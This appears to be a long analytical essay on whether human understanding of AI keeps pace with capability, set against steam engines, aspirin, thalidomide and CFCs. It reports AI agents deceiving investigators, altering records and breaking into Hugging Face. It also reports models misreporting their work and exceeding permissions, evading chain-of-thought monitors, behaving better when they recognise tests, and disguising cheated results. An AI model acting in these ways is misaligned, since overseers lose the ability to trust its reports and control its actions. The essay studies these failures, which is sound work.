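The investigators therefore delegated much of the analysis to what they call "often-unreliable AI agents". These agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the attackers. The agents missed a large amount of data when preparing an early chart, invented differences between two datasets and produced more than a thousand pages of analysis that was often hard to follow. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. One summary didn't make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious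 and deceptive. The investigators didn't catch the model lying to them, but aren't confident they would have noticed.

The count of messages is more reliable than the explanation of the agents' motives. The investigators searched their transcripts for the agents that had written 100 randomly chosen messages and found nearly all of them. They had no equally simple way to check whether a summary of an agent's reasoning was fair. About 7% of the transcripts contained records that agents had altered, although the alterations the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot.

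Wiener worried that people would understand what a fast machine had done only after it was too late to matter. In this case, people learned most of what happened within about six weeks. The lessons were still useful for later models, but they didn't help Hugging Face. The investigators think they couldn't have done the work in the time available without AI.

### Whether the repairs worked

OpenAI locked away the research model, isolated its test systems more strictly and extended its automatic monitoring of chains of thought. It says the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI made these improvements after it knew what the agents had done, which weakens this claim.

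A fairer test came on 20 September, when an agent in a training run that was supposed to be offline reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. Detection was much faster than in July, when 12 days passed between the first messages and OpenAI's discovery that its agents were involved, but the isolation had failed again. The response looks slow by OpenAI's new standard for serious alerts, under which staff should pause a run if they can't rule out a false alarm within half an hour.

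OpenAI then paused training, tests and other uses involving tools for its most capable models. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that training resumed only after the company had cut off the models' internet access. This is a blunt solution, but it doesn't require anyone to understand why the agents kept looking for a way out.

### A model that failed its tests

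OpenAI designed GPT-6.1 Astra to do longer and more complex jobs with less human help, and planned to release it in October 2026. On 28 September it announced that it had shelved the model. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model sometimes misreported what it had done and went beyond what it was allowed to do. According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but the public doesn't know which ones.

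OpenAI made this decision before it knew why the model had got worse. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the company still planned to investigate. The fault may have come with an improvement. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model was less "lazy", or less likely to give up on a difficult task, and that it was hard to balance this against staying within limits. OpenAI had seen something similar in July, when agents that worked on a task for longer were more likely to end up on the message board. But nobody has shown that persistence caused the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra.

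This is the most encouraging of the three cases. People can see that a model scores worse than the previous one without knowing how it works, and OpenAI acted on the result despite a commercial reason not to. It helped that the company was testing whether agents stay within their permissions, which it had good reason to do after the summer. In April 2025, by contrast, it had no test for flattery.

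OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes its system card, in which OpenAI describes the model's tests and risks. On most alignment tests, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, the previous release. However, it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, which sounds like a milder form of one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1. It was also better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, so one of OpenAI's main repairs after July may become less effective.

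### When a model recognises the test

The same system card reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes its good scores harder to trust. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a similar problem, as it misbehaved more when Anthropic's researchers suppressed its recognition of tests. The higher rate isn't an estimate of how often Sonnet misbehaves with real users, because the researchers were interfering with the model. But this evidence from inside the model did change a safety judgement, by showing that the original score wasn't reliable on its own. Anthropic still released the model.

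Reading a model's reasoning can also change how people judge its answer. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* mentions an Anthropic system card describing an agent that widened a confidence interval, the range it gave for a result, to make a cheated solution "look plausible" to human reviewers. Someone who saw only the answer might have mistaken the wider range for honest caution.

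### Which incidents become public

Incident reports can prove that a failure is possible, but they rarely show how often it happens, because nobody writes a report when an update works. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If the update that made the model flatter users was among them, one in five failed, but a sample that small is compatible with a true failure rate between about 0.5% and 72%.

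Agents behaved deceptively in about 25 of the 44 incidents that METR's report analysed, but we can't infer from this how often agents deceive people, because runs without incidents weren't counted. The report's figure for cheating is more useful because it takes honest successes into account. At least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating.

The public also relies on developers for information, though more in some cases than in others. Millions of people could see for themselves that GPT-4o was flattering them, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew it was responsible. But for GPT-6.1 Astra, outsiders have only OpenAI's description of tests it hasn't named, so they can't check whether the company would have shelved another model with the same scores.

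OpenAI set limits on the independent investigation of the July attack. The company chose the dates it covered and could redact non-public information, although the investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern. METR had called for investigations that trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the planned fixes address the cause. The Decoder reports that this work could take weeks or months.

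Wijk and colleagues also admit that concern about future access influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they say they stand by their conclusions. If their report was too damaging to OpenAI, other companies might not invite investigators in after a serious incident.

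## Whether understanding keeps pace with capability

People needed about six weeks, and a lot of help from AI, to work out most of what OpenAI's agents had done in July 2026. Some researchers expect such delays to get longer, because AI systems are improving faster than people are learning to understand them. In April 2025, Amodei called this a "race between interpretability and model intelligence". Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, made the argument more broadly in *Science* in June 2026.

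### Why the gap might widen

Amodei thought that the AI equivalent of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as early as 2026 or 2027. He also said he would bet strongly on an "MRI for AI", a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced models, within five to ten years (2030 to 2035). If both forecasts are right, people will depend on extremely capable systems for three to nine years before they can examine them properly.

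Amodei wanted more researchers to enter the field and rival companies to invest more in it. He also supported limits on chip exports to China, partly because democratic countries with a lead of one or two years could spend some of that time on interpretability. Even the full lead would be shorter than the smallest gap his dates imply, so the research would also have to speed up. He doubted that companies would slow down over safety without much stronger evidence of danger. OpenAI did pause training in September 2026, but only until it had cut off its models' internet access.

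Horvitz and West distinguish two kinds of opacity in AI, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI*. Operational opacity arises when AI systems design and refine other AI systems, so that people see the results but find it harder to explain how they were produced. Interactional opacity arises when AI systems communicate with one another in ways that drift away from human language and reasoning. Horvitz and West also fear that people will gradually lose interest in understanding AI. They don't think anyone needs to know every parameter, since even partial understanding can help people catch risks before they become hard to undo.

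This argument allows for progress in understanding, provided capability grows faster. It is stronger if each new model makes some of the old knowledge obsolete. The evidence is better for some of its claims than for others.

### Two measures of capability

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR measures time horizons instead. It estimates how long skilled people need for a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to a model. The model's 50% horizon is how long people need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

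| Measure | Model | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch index | GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| Epoch index | o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| Epoch index | GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| Epoch index | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |
| METR 50% horizon | GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| METR 50% horizon | GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| METR 50% horizon | Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
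| METR 50% horizon | Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. But the index has no natural unit, so the figures don't mean that GPT-6 Astra is a third more capable than GPT-4. METR's unit is easier to interpret, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. METR's March 2026 correction also lowered recent results by up to 20%, which hardly affects the trend, because a 20% cut would still leave GPT-5's horizon at about 49 times GPT-4's, instead of 61 times. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic both estimated in 2026 that horizons were doubling about every four months.

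Horizons are much shorter at an 80% success rate than at 50%. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the longest 80% horizon as 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. If the 80% horizon kept doubling every four months, it would reach eight hours in about ten months. In the institute's survey, the median expert gave even odds of an eight-hour horizon by 2030, and the median superforecaster (someone with a record of accurate predictions) by 2028. Both groups therefore expected the trend to slow down a lot, though there is little serious dispute that capability has grown quickly so far.

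Neither measure shows how much harder the newer models are to understand. If interpretability researchers take 18 months to develop a method for today's best model, and the horizon doubles every four months, the best model at the end of that period would have a horizon about 23 times longer. It wouldn't necessarily be 23 times harder to explain. In the inneratom-ai group's test, a hundredfold increase in the weights of Google's Gemma 3 models came with only a twentyfold increase in the neurons needed per token, which is at least a hint about how difficulty changes with size.

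### A new model every few months

A detailed map of one model is mostly useless for the next. Developers usually start training from random weights, so the new model may represent a concept with a completely different group of neurons than the old one did. Even two maps of the same model can differ when they are made with sparse autoencoders.

The methods for making maps carry over much better, and so do some of the findings. Amodei recalls that when he and his colleagues moved from image networks to language models, they found some readable single neurons like those they had seen before. Vetter and colleagues found similar persona features in four different open models. Researchers who know that a harmful character often has its own direction in the activations can look for that direction in a new model. The claim that each model is a new object of study therefore seems about half right.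 A safety verdict on one model doesn't carry over to the next, since a new model can have faults that its predecessor didn't, as OpenAI found with GPT-6.1 Astra.

### AI that builds AI, and agents that talk

There is good evidence that AI does a growing share of the work of building AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. In September, Anthropic said that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Both figures are the company's own, and its own models produced the ratings behind the second.

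It is less clear that having AI write the training code reduces people's understanding. People never designed the mechanisms inside a neural network, so they have no design knowledge of them to lose. But they can lose track of why the training procedure is the way it is. Weizenbaum complained about programs whose programmers had moved on. When AI writes the code, there may never have been a person who understood it. Horvitz and West suggest that systems that help build AI should also produce explanations and supporting information for people to examine.

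IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* quotes a member of a panel of 272 experts surveyed in late 2025. The expert asked who would be able to audit AI agents spread across several continents, and thought that with 100 or 200 of them linked together, "no one would know what was going on". This was one person's comment, not a finding of the survey. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is good evidence that communicating agents are hard to oversee. It is weaker evidence that agents' language is drifting away from ours, because the investigators' main obstacle was the amount of text.

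### Money and people

Figures on staff and spending would help test the claim that more money goes to capability, but AI companies don't regularly publish what they spend on interpretability. Amodei said interpretability gets less attention than the constant stream of new models, and he urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into it. He knows the industry well, but he was also recruiting for the field and advertising Anthropic's commitment to it.

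Many researchers share his view of the balance. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported that 70% of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 wanted society to give AI safety research more priority. The survey's first example of such research was work on making algorithms easier for people to interpret. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reported that the figure was 72% in the next round, carried out in December 2024. Neither figure measures actual spending on safety research.

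Park thinks people will need mathematics to make sense of AI, and he gives figures on the field's funding. By analysts' estimates, the US administration proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's mathematics budget by more than 70%. Congress rejected most of the proposed cuts and kept the foundation's total budget roughly flat. But mathematics programmes still lost more than $14 million in grants they had already been promised, and George Washington University admitted no new funded doctoral students in mathematics in 2026. These losses matter for interpretability if it is short of people who can recognise the mathematics inside a network, though few of the students who missed out would have worked on AI.

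### What a measure of understanding would record

Understanding has no agreed measure comparable to METR's horizon for capability. One option is to count the features researchers have found. Amodei reports more than 30 million in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. By that estimate, researchers had found at most about 3% of them. But the total is a guess, and a larger autoencoder can raise the count by splitting known features into finer ones.

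The total number of neurons is known, but the share that counts as readable depends on the definition of "readable". The share of prompts that circuits explain depends on the researchers' own judgement. Gao's strictest test is probably the most meaningful measure, but it can't show progress as long as every method scores zero on it.

Understanding has still improved somewhat. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) stated that researchers couldn't explain, in terms humans can understand, how general-purpose models arrive at their outputs. A year later, Anthropic used attribution graphs to give partial explanations for some prompts. Without a common scale, nobody can tell whether understanding or capability improved more over that period.

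Auditing games may be the best starting point, because their organisers know the right answers. Each year, an independent group could plant flaws in some copies of the newest models, leave other copies alone, and give auditors a fixed number of hours to find the flaws. The group would have to report false alarms as well as flaws found. It would need to plant about 100 flaws a year to reliably detect a fall from 60% to 40% in the share that auditors find. With only 20 flaws a year, a fall from 12 found to 8 could easily be luck.

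The flaws would have to be new each time. Amodei compares interpretability to a hidden test, which stays informative only if developers don't train against it. He warns that even using the results to guide changes to training gradually leaks information about the test into the model.

### Explanations written by AI

Optimists start from the fact that a network's developers can see every weight, record every activation and rerun the same prompt as often as they like. However, outsiders can do this only with open models. Park points out that a few private firms now do most of the work on the most capable systems and limit access to them.

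AI can also do much of the interpretability work. At one minute per feature, a person would need 500,000 hours, or about 280 working years, to label the 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic used an AI system to label the model's features. If better models also make better interpretability researchers, understanding could speed up along with capability. Chen and colleagues' automated researchers, which made progress on ten known alignment problems at about $4 an hour, suggest that this could work wherever there is a good metric to optimize.

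People can estimate how accurate the AI's labels are overall by checking a small random sample. If experts check 1,000 labels and find that 50 are wrong, the overall error rate is about 5%, give or take 1.4 percentage points, even if there are many millions of labels. But a random sample is unlikely to catch errors in rare features. If ten of the 30 million features were involved in deceiving people, and the AI had mislabelled all ten, a sample of 1,000 would have about a 1 in 3,000 chance of including any of them. Checkers could look for features connected with deception, but they would have to find them using the labels, which would be wrong for these ten.

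A better way to check an explanation is to test its predictions, as Goodfire's researchers did with their descriptions of neurons. A program can run such tests millions of times. A conclusion such as "this model has no plan to deceive its users" is much harder to test because it covers situations that nobody has tried.

Mathematics should be an easier case, because mathematicians can check a proof without trusting whoever wrote it. Park describes how an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős in May 2026. The conjecture proposed an upper limit on how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and the model found arrangements that exceed it. Nine mathematicians checked the argument and published a version in human mathematical language on the day of OpenAI's announcement. They had to discuss, simplify and improve the proof before others in the field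 could absorb it. Human understanding kept up in this case, but explaining the result took the work of nine experts.

Automating the check turned out to be harder. One team asked an AI system to translate the disproof into Lean, a language in which a computer can verify proofs. Lean's libraries lacked some of the necessary number theory, and the system filled the gap with placeholders that passed the computer's checks but proved nothing. Another team completed a translation only by assuming the two deepest results the disproof relied on. Someone still has to read which parts were verified and which were assumed. In interpretability, few claims about a language model are even exact enough to put into Lean.

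### What researchers expected

In their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked 912 researchers whether users of typical state-of-the-art AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the "true reasons" for a system's choice, meaning that the system would correctly explain its internal decision-making in a way people can understand. The median answer was "unlikely", defined as a 10–40% chance, and only 20% of respondents thought it more likely than not. On another question, the median answer was an even chance that at least some state-of-the-art systems in 2043 could be trusted to explain their actions accurately. The higher estimate for 2043 may not mean that respondents expected much progress, because some systems could meet such a standard before typical ones do.

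*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys are sensitive to wording and to who takes part. Respondents to Grace's survey gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every occupation only by 2116, although the two are almost the same thing. Only 15% of the researchers contacted took part, and publishing papers on AI doesn't make someone good at forecasting.

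They also badly underestimated at least one capability. In 2023, they expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals. Less than three years later, Timothy Gowers, one of the nine mathematicians who checked the Erdős result, wrote that he would have recommended it to the field's most prestigious journal without hesitation if a person had submitted it. One result doesn't show that AI can do this routinely, but 22 years now looks far too long. The respondents might have been just as wrong about understanding, in either direction. So far, though, their pessimism fits the results of tests in which a model's chain of thought still often leaves out a hint that changed its answer.

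AI Impacts, the research project that runs these surveys, published its next round in September 2026. Neither its announcement, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, nor Portfolio's account of the results mentions the question about true reasons, so it isn't clear whether the researchers were asked it again. Even if they were, they answered in December 2024, before Anthropic published its attribution graphs. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably also underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences the survey draws on.

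### Anthropic's goal for 2027

In his essay, Amodei said that Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. This is less ambitious than the MRI for AI models he envisions, which would also diagnose a model's overall strengths and weaknesses, but it is hard to tell whether the goal has been met without a complete list of a real model's problems. He also didn't specify how many false alarms would be acceptable.

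The public evidence from 2026 suggests the goal was still some way off. In AuditBench, the best tool, which didn't look inside the models, led to a correct guess in only 58% of runs. Anthropic's best practical result was probably its work on Claude Sonnet 4.5's ability to recognize tests, but that work addressed only one problem, and researchers already suspected what to look for.

Anthropic could still meet the goal for a limited set of known problems, such as a model recognising tests or hiding an ability. Others could check this if Anthropic published in advance the list of problems, the number of hours an audit may take and the highest acceptable rate of false alarms. If "by 2027" means by the end of that year, Anthropic has just over a year left. At the recent rate, METR's time horizons would grow another eightfold in that time.

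## Technologies used before they were understood

In the essay that set Anthropic's goal for 2027, Amodei also calls people's ignorance of how their own AI systems work "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". Dean Ball disagrees in Hyperdimensional, pointing out that people ran steam engines for a long time knowing only that they worked, and that efforts to understand them produced thermodynamics, the science of heat and work. Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, thinks people generally use technologies before they understand them. People have farmed for about ten thousand years, but molecular biology is only a few decades old.

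Amodei's claim is therefore wrong if taken literally. But the precedents are reassuring only if people's ignorance did little harm, and the results varied widely across four well-known cases.

| Technology | In use from | Later explanation | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engine | 1712 | How much work heat can do (1824) | 112 |
| Aspirin | 1899 | How it reduces pain and inflammation (1971) | 72 |
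| Thalidomide | 1957 | Which protein it binds to (2010) | 53 |
| CFC refrigerants | about 1930 | How they destroy ozone (1974) | 44 |

These explanations are of different kinds, so the shrinking gaps don't show that science has been catching up faster.

### Steam engines

Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 pumped water out of a coal mine in the English Midlands. Steam filled a cylinder, a spray of cold water condensed it, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston into the partial vacuum. Scientists had known about air pressure since the 17th century, so they could explain what moved the piston. But they had no theory of heat and couldn't say how much work an engine could get from a given amount of coal.

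Sadi Carnot, a French engineer, argued in 1824 that the limit on a heat engine's efficiency depends only on the temperatures between which it works. In modern form, the largest share of heat that an engine can turn into work is 1 − T(cold)/T(hot), with temperatures measured from absolute zero. With steam at 100 °C (373 kelvin) and a condenser at 30 °C (303 kelvin), the limit is 19%. Raising the steam to 180 °C raises the limit to 33%. Carnot reached his conclusion while believing that heat was an indestructible fluid, an idea that physicists gave up around 1850.

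Water boils at 180 °C under about ten times atmospheric pressure. When a boiler will burst depends on the metal, so Carnot's theory doesn't predict it. The stress in the wall of a cylindrical boiler is roughly the pressure times the radius, divided by the wall's thickness, so corrosion that halves the thickness doubles the stress. Nancy Leveson, who studies software safety, compared early high-pressure engines with computer software in an essay reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021).

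By 1838, exploding steamboat engines had killed more than 2,000 Americans, according to *Exploding Steamboats, Senate Debates, and Technical Reports*. Alabama began requiring inspections in 1826 and other states followed, but Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* explains that these laws did little because they covered only travel within each state. The federal government paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to investigate the explosions. The institute tested boiler iron and rejected a popular theory that the explosions came from hydrogen released when water touched red-hot metal.

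Congress passed a weak steamboat safety law in 1838 and a stronger one in 1852, after seven explosions had killed more than 700 people in eight months, according to *Steamboat Act of 1852*. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) describes the second law's changes, including those to the rules for engineers and the safety devices on board, and the new federal inspection service.

*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* found that the 1852 law sharply reduced explosions at first, unlike the 1838 law. It also found that boilers had been getting steadily safer per passenger-mile from the beginning. Deaths could still rise, because if traffic grows tenfold while the risk per mile halves, five times as many people die. The study suggests that federal research on boilers may have improved safety more than the rules did. If so, the useful knowledge was about how boilers fail,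 which engineers could learn without a complete theory of heat.

### Aspirin

Felix Hoffmann, a chemist at the German company Bayer, made a pure sample of aspirin in August 1897. *Novel Applications of NSAIDs* recounts that Bayer's research director, Heinrich Dreser, tested it on animals and found that it reduced fever, pain and inflammation. Bayer began selling it in 1899. People had taken related substances from plants for centuries. In the 18th century, the English clergyman Edward Stone gave willow bark to 50 patients with fevers and reported success. A trial of that size can reveal a strong benefit but not a rare harm. Even if none of 50 patients has a serious side effect, the true rate could still be about 6%.

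Doctors learned much about aspirin through decades of use. Lawrence Craven reported that it might prevent heart attacks and strokes but might also cause bleeding. He was right about both, though he didn't know how aspirin worked. *Advances in Our Understanding of “Resistance” to Antiplatelet Agents* treats his reports as forerunners of the large trials that came later. According to *Aspirin*, a review of the drug's pharmacology, drugs that act on blood platelets, as aspirin does, reduce non-fatal heart attacks and strokes by 25–30% in patients who already have cardiovascular disease.

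In 1971, the British pharmacologist John Vane showed that aspirin suppresses the production of prostaglandins, which help cause inflammation. He shared a Nobel Prize in 1982. *Variability in the Responsiveness to Low-Dose Aspirin* credits Philip Majerus and his collaborators with working out the molecular mechanism in the mid-1970s, using radioactively labelled aspirin. Yet the University of Chicago Chronicle's *How aspirin works* (1995) described the mechanism as a mystery that researchers at the university had only just solved. They had found that part of the aspirin molecule sticks inside a tunnel in an enzyme and blocks the raw material for prostaglandins. When people came to understand aspirin therefore depends on how much detail counts as understanding.

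The body has two forms of this enzyme. One is active in nearly all cells and helps protect the stomach, and the other appears during inflammation. The Chicago researchers hoped that knowing the difference would lead to drugs with fewer side effects. In 1999 Merck began selling Vioxx, which mainly blocks the second form. It withdrew the drug in 2004 after a trial found about twice as many heart attacks and strokes among patients who took it. Knowing the mechanism had helped chemists design Vioxx, but trials on people were needed to establish the danger.

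Long experience can substitute for knowing how a product works if many people use it in similar ways and someone tracks the results, but it can still miss rare harms. Aspirin had been in use for about 80 years before researchers linked it, around 1980, to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness in children recovering from flu or chickenpox. Nobody had predicted this link from Vane's discovery. Cases became much rarer once parents and doctors stopped giving aspirin to children with these infections.

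### Thalidomide

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957. Rodents had survived enormous doses, so the drug seemed much safer than barbiturates, which often killed people who overdosed. Pregnant women also took it for morning sickness, although the company had not tested it on pregnant animals.

In November 1961, Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, linked thalidomide to a wave of babies born with missing or shortened limbs. William McBride, an Australian obstetrician, also suspected the link. The drug's maker, Grünenthal, withdrew it in West Germany within days, but some other countries took months to follow. Thalidomide injured more than 10,000 children, many of whom died in infancy. Even a single dose at the wrong point in early pregnancy could cause these injuries.

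Testing thalidomide on pregnant animals might not have prevented the disaster, because mice and rats are much less sensitive than people to the harm it does to a fetus. Rabbits are a better guide, but a company that had tested the drug only on rats might have concluded that it was safe.

The United States had few thalidomide birth defects because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the drug. She found the safety data inadequate, and reports of nerve damage in long-term users worried her. She didn't know at first that the drug caused birth defects, let alone how, but she could withhold approval because the manufacturer had to satisfy her that the drug was safe and couldn't do so.

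In 2010, Japanese researchers identified thalidomide's main target as cereblon, a protein that helps cells mark other proteins for destruction. Thalidomide changes which proteins cereblon marks, and work published in 2018 suggests that the drug's injuries arise partly because cells destroy a protein that developing limbs need.

By 2010, doctors had been using thalidomide again for decades. It relieves a painful complication of leprosy, for which the FDA approved it in 1998, and it also treats multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. American rules required registration, contraception and pregnancy tests for women who could become pregnant. Regulators could write these rules without knowing the drug's molecular target because they knew who was at risk and when. But the rules work only if people follow them, and in Brazil, where many leprosy patients took thalidomide, babies with the same injuries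 were born long after 1961.

Thalidomide is a poor test of whether good intentions are enough, because its maker, Grünenthal, was not very careful. The company advertised the drug as completely safe and was slow to act on reports of nerve damage.

### CFCs

CFCs are a better test of whether good intentions ensure good results. Refrigerators in the 1920s used chemicals such as ammonia, sulphur dioxide and methyl chloride, which could poison people if they leaked. Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, and his colleagues looked for a substitute that would boil at the right temperature, wouldn't burn and wasn't toxic. They chose CFCs, which are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine, and tested them on animals. In 1930, Midgley demonstrated one to other chemists by inhaling it and blowing out a candle with it. It had passed every test its makers had thought of, and it probably saved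 lives.

CFCs were safe in a kitchen because they hardly react with anything, but this also meant that nothing in the lower atmosphere broke them down. James Lovelock, a British scientist, measured them in air over the Atlantic in the early 1970s and wrote that their presence posed no conceivable hazard. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out what would happen to them. CFCs slowly rise into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms (Cl), which react with ozone (O₃) and then with single oxygen atoms (O):

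Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Each cycle ends with the chlorine atom free again, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause more skin cancer.

Chemists in 1930 understood their refrigerant very well, but they didn't know how it would affect the upper atmosphere, and they couldn't have found out by examining a refrigerator. In the terms of the theorem on incomplete goals, the ozone layer was an attribute that nobody had named. The same could happen with AI. Someone who could completely explain the medical model's circuits would still have to check on its users to learn that they had stopped seeing their doctors.

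British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica in 1985. Models had not predicted it because they left out reactions on the surfaces of polar clouds. In the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, governments agreed to cut CFC production while scientists were still confirming that CFCs were the cause, and they later strengthened the treaty to phase CFCs out. The most common CFC refrigerant lasts about 100 years in the atmosphere, so about 61% of what leaked out in any year is still there 50 years later. According to a 2022 United Nations assessment, ozone over Antarctica was expected to return to its 1980 level around 2066. Many manufacturers switched to hydrofluorocarbons, which do not deplete the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to reduce those too.

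Midgley's team could hardly have foreseen in 1930 that CFCs would damage the ozone layer. Manufacturers who kept defending CFCs after 1974 don't have that excuse, because by then they had a specific warning.

### Intellectual debt

In *Intellectual Debt*, Zittrain (2022), a scholar of law and technology, argues that people take on "intellectual debt" when they use an answer before anyone can explain it. He first published the argument as an essay in 2019. One of his examples is modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake and whose mechanism is listed as unknown in its own leaflet. He thinks such debt is often worth taking on, and that only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because nobody knows how it works. But he worries that machine learning is spreading the practice from medicine to almost everything.

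He worries that without a theory, people can't tell where a system will fail. Students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology changed a photograph of a cat so slightly that it looked the same to people, but Google's image-recognition software classified it as guacamole. A theory gives people some warning, because they can notice when its assumptions no longer hold.

Zittrain also worries about systems that interact. In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon were setting prices for the same used biology book by formula. One charged 99.83% of the other's price, and the other charged 127.059% of the first one's, so each round of updates multiplied both prices by about 1.27. A biologist noticed the book at $1.7 million, a price that a $50 book would pass after about 44 rounds at that rate. Both formulas were simple and made sense on their own. Combinations of systems are also hard to test because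 there are so many. For example, twenty drugs form 190 pairs and more than a million possible combinations.

He also worries that companies hold much of the data and many of the models, so the academics who might work out a theory can't study them. He proposes a public "balance sheet" that records where society relies on unexplained answers. Companies would deposit data and algorithms that the public depends on, so that researchers could examine them and see which debts are most urgent.

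This proposal is sensible, but the metaphor has limits. A borrower usually knows how much money they owe. In 1960, the balance sheet would have listed aspirin and thalidomide in much the same way, as "mechanism unknown", with no indication of which was more dangerous. It might have left out CFCs, since chemists could explain how they worked. A useful balance sheet would also need to record who is exposed, which groups and conditions the tests left out, and whether anyone could undo the damage.

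### The Wright brothers and the 747

Cheng reports that Anthropic's interpretability team compares using AI today to routinely flying 747s with roughly the Wright brothers' understanding of flight. The Wrights first flew in 1903, and the 747 first flew in 1969. In between, engineers learned a great deal from wind tunnels, test flights and crashes, and used that knowledge to design the larger aircraft. AI developers have built much more capable models without a similar advance in understanding, mostly by training larger networks on more data.

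The comparison with early aviation may be too generous to AI developers. In 1901, the Wright brothers tested about 200 small wing shapes in a home-made wind tunnel, after finding that published figures for lift didn't match their gliders' performance. They could then calculate roughly how much lift a new wing would produce before building it. AI developers can predict a larger model's loss fairly well, but they are much worse at predicting which abilities or faults it will have.

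Cheng himself thinks that understanding may never catch up. He argues that if people could fully describe a language model in readable rules, those rules would amount to an expert system, a type of program from the 1980s that followed handwritten rules. Expert systems were much weaker than today's models, so he concludes that the models' valuable abilities are the ones that no such rules can capture. But the failure of expert systems shows only that the rules people wrote in the 1980s were inadequate. The network that adds modulo 113 is a small counterexample, since it learned its ability and researchers later explained that ability almost completely.

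### Where the comparisons break down

People remember these four cases because they are striking. Few people outside medicine have heard of the many drugs with unknown mechanisms that turned out to be reasonably safe, or of those that companies abandoned. We therefore can't use these cases to estimate how often ignorance leads to harm. A better study would take every drug approved in a certain period and compare how often regulators later withdrew or restricted those with known and unknown mechanisms at approval. Even that would be hard to interpret, because the two groups might treat different diseases.

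The harms also differed in how quickly people noticed them and how much of the damage they could undo. A boiler explosion is obvious immediately, while CFCs damaged the ozone layer for years before anyone suspected it. Withdrawing thalidomide prevented new injuries within months, but it couldn't help the children already affected. Some AI systems are easier to withdraw than others. OpenAI took about a day to restore the previous version of GPT-4o, but a company can't recall a model once people have downloaded its weights. Newcomen's engines spread slowly, with roughly a hundred built in the first 20 years, whereas an update to ChatGPT can reach hundreds of millions of people within days.

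A more basic difference is that none of these technologies could pursue goals or recognise a test. A corroded boiler is equally weak whether or not an inspector is present, and aspirin has the same chemistry in a trial as at home. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved better when it recognised that it was being tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars are a partial precedent, since their software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. However, engineers had installed that software deliberately, and investigators who found it could learn its purpose.

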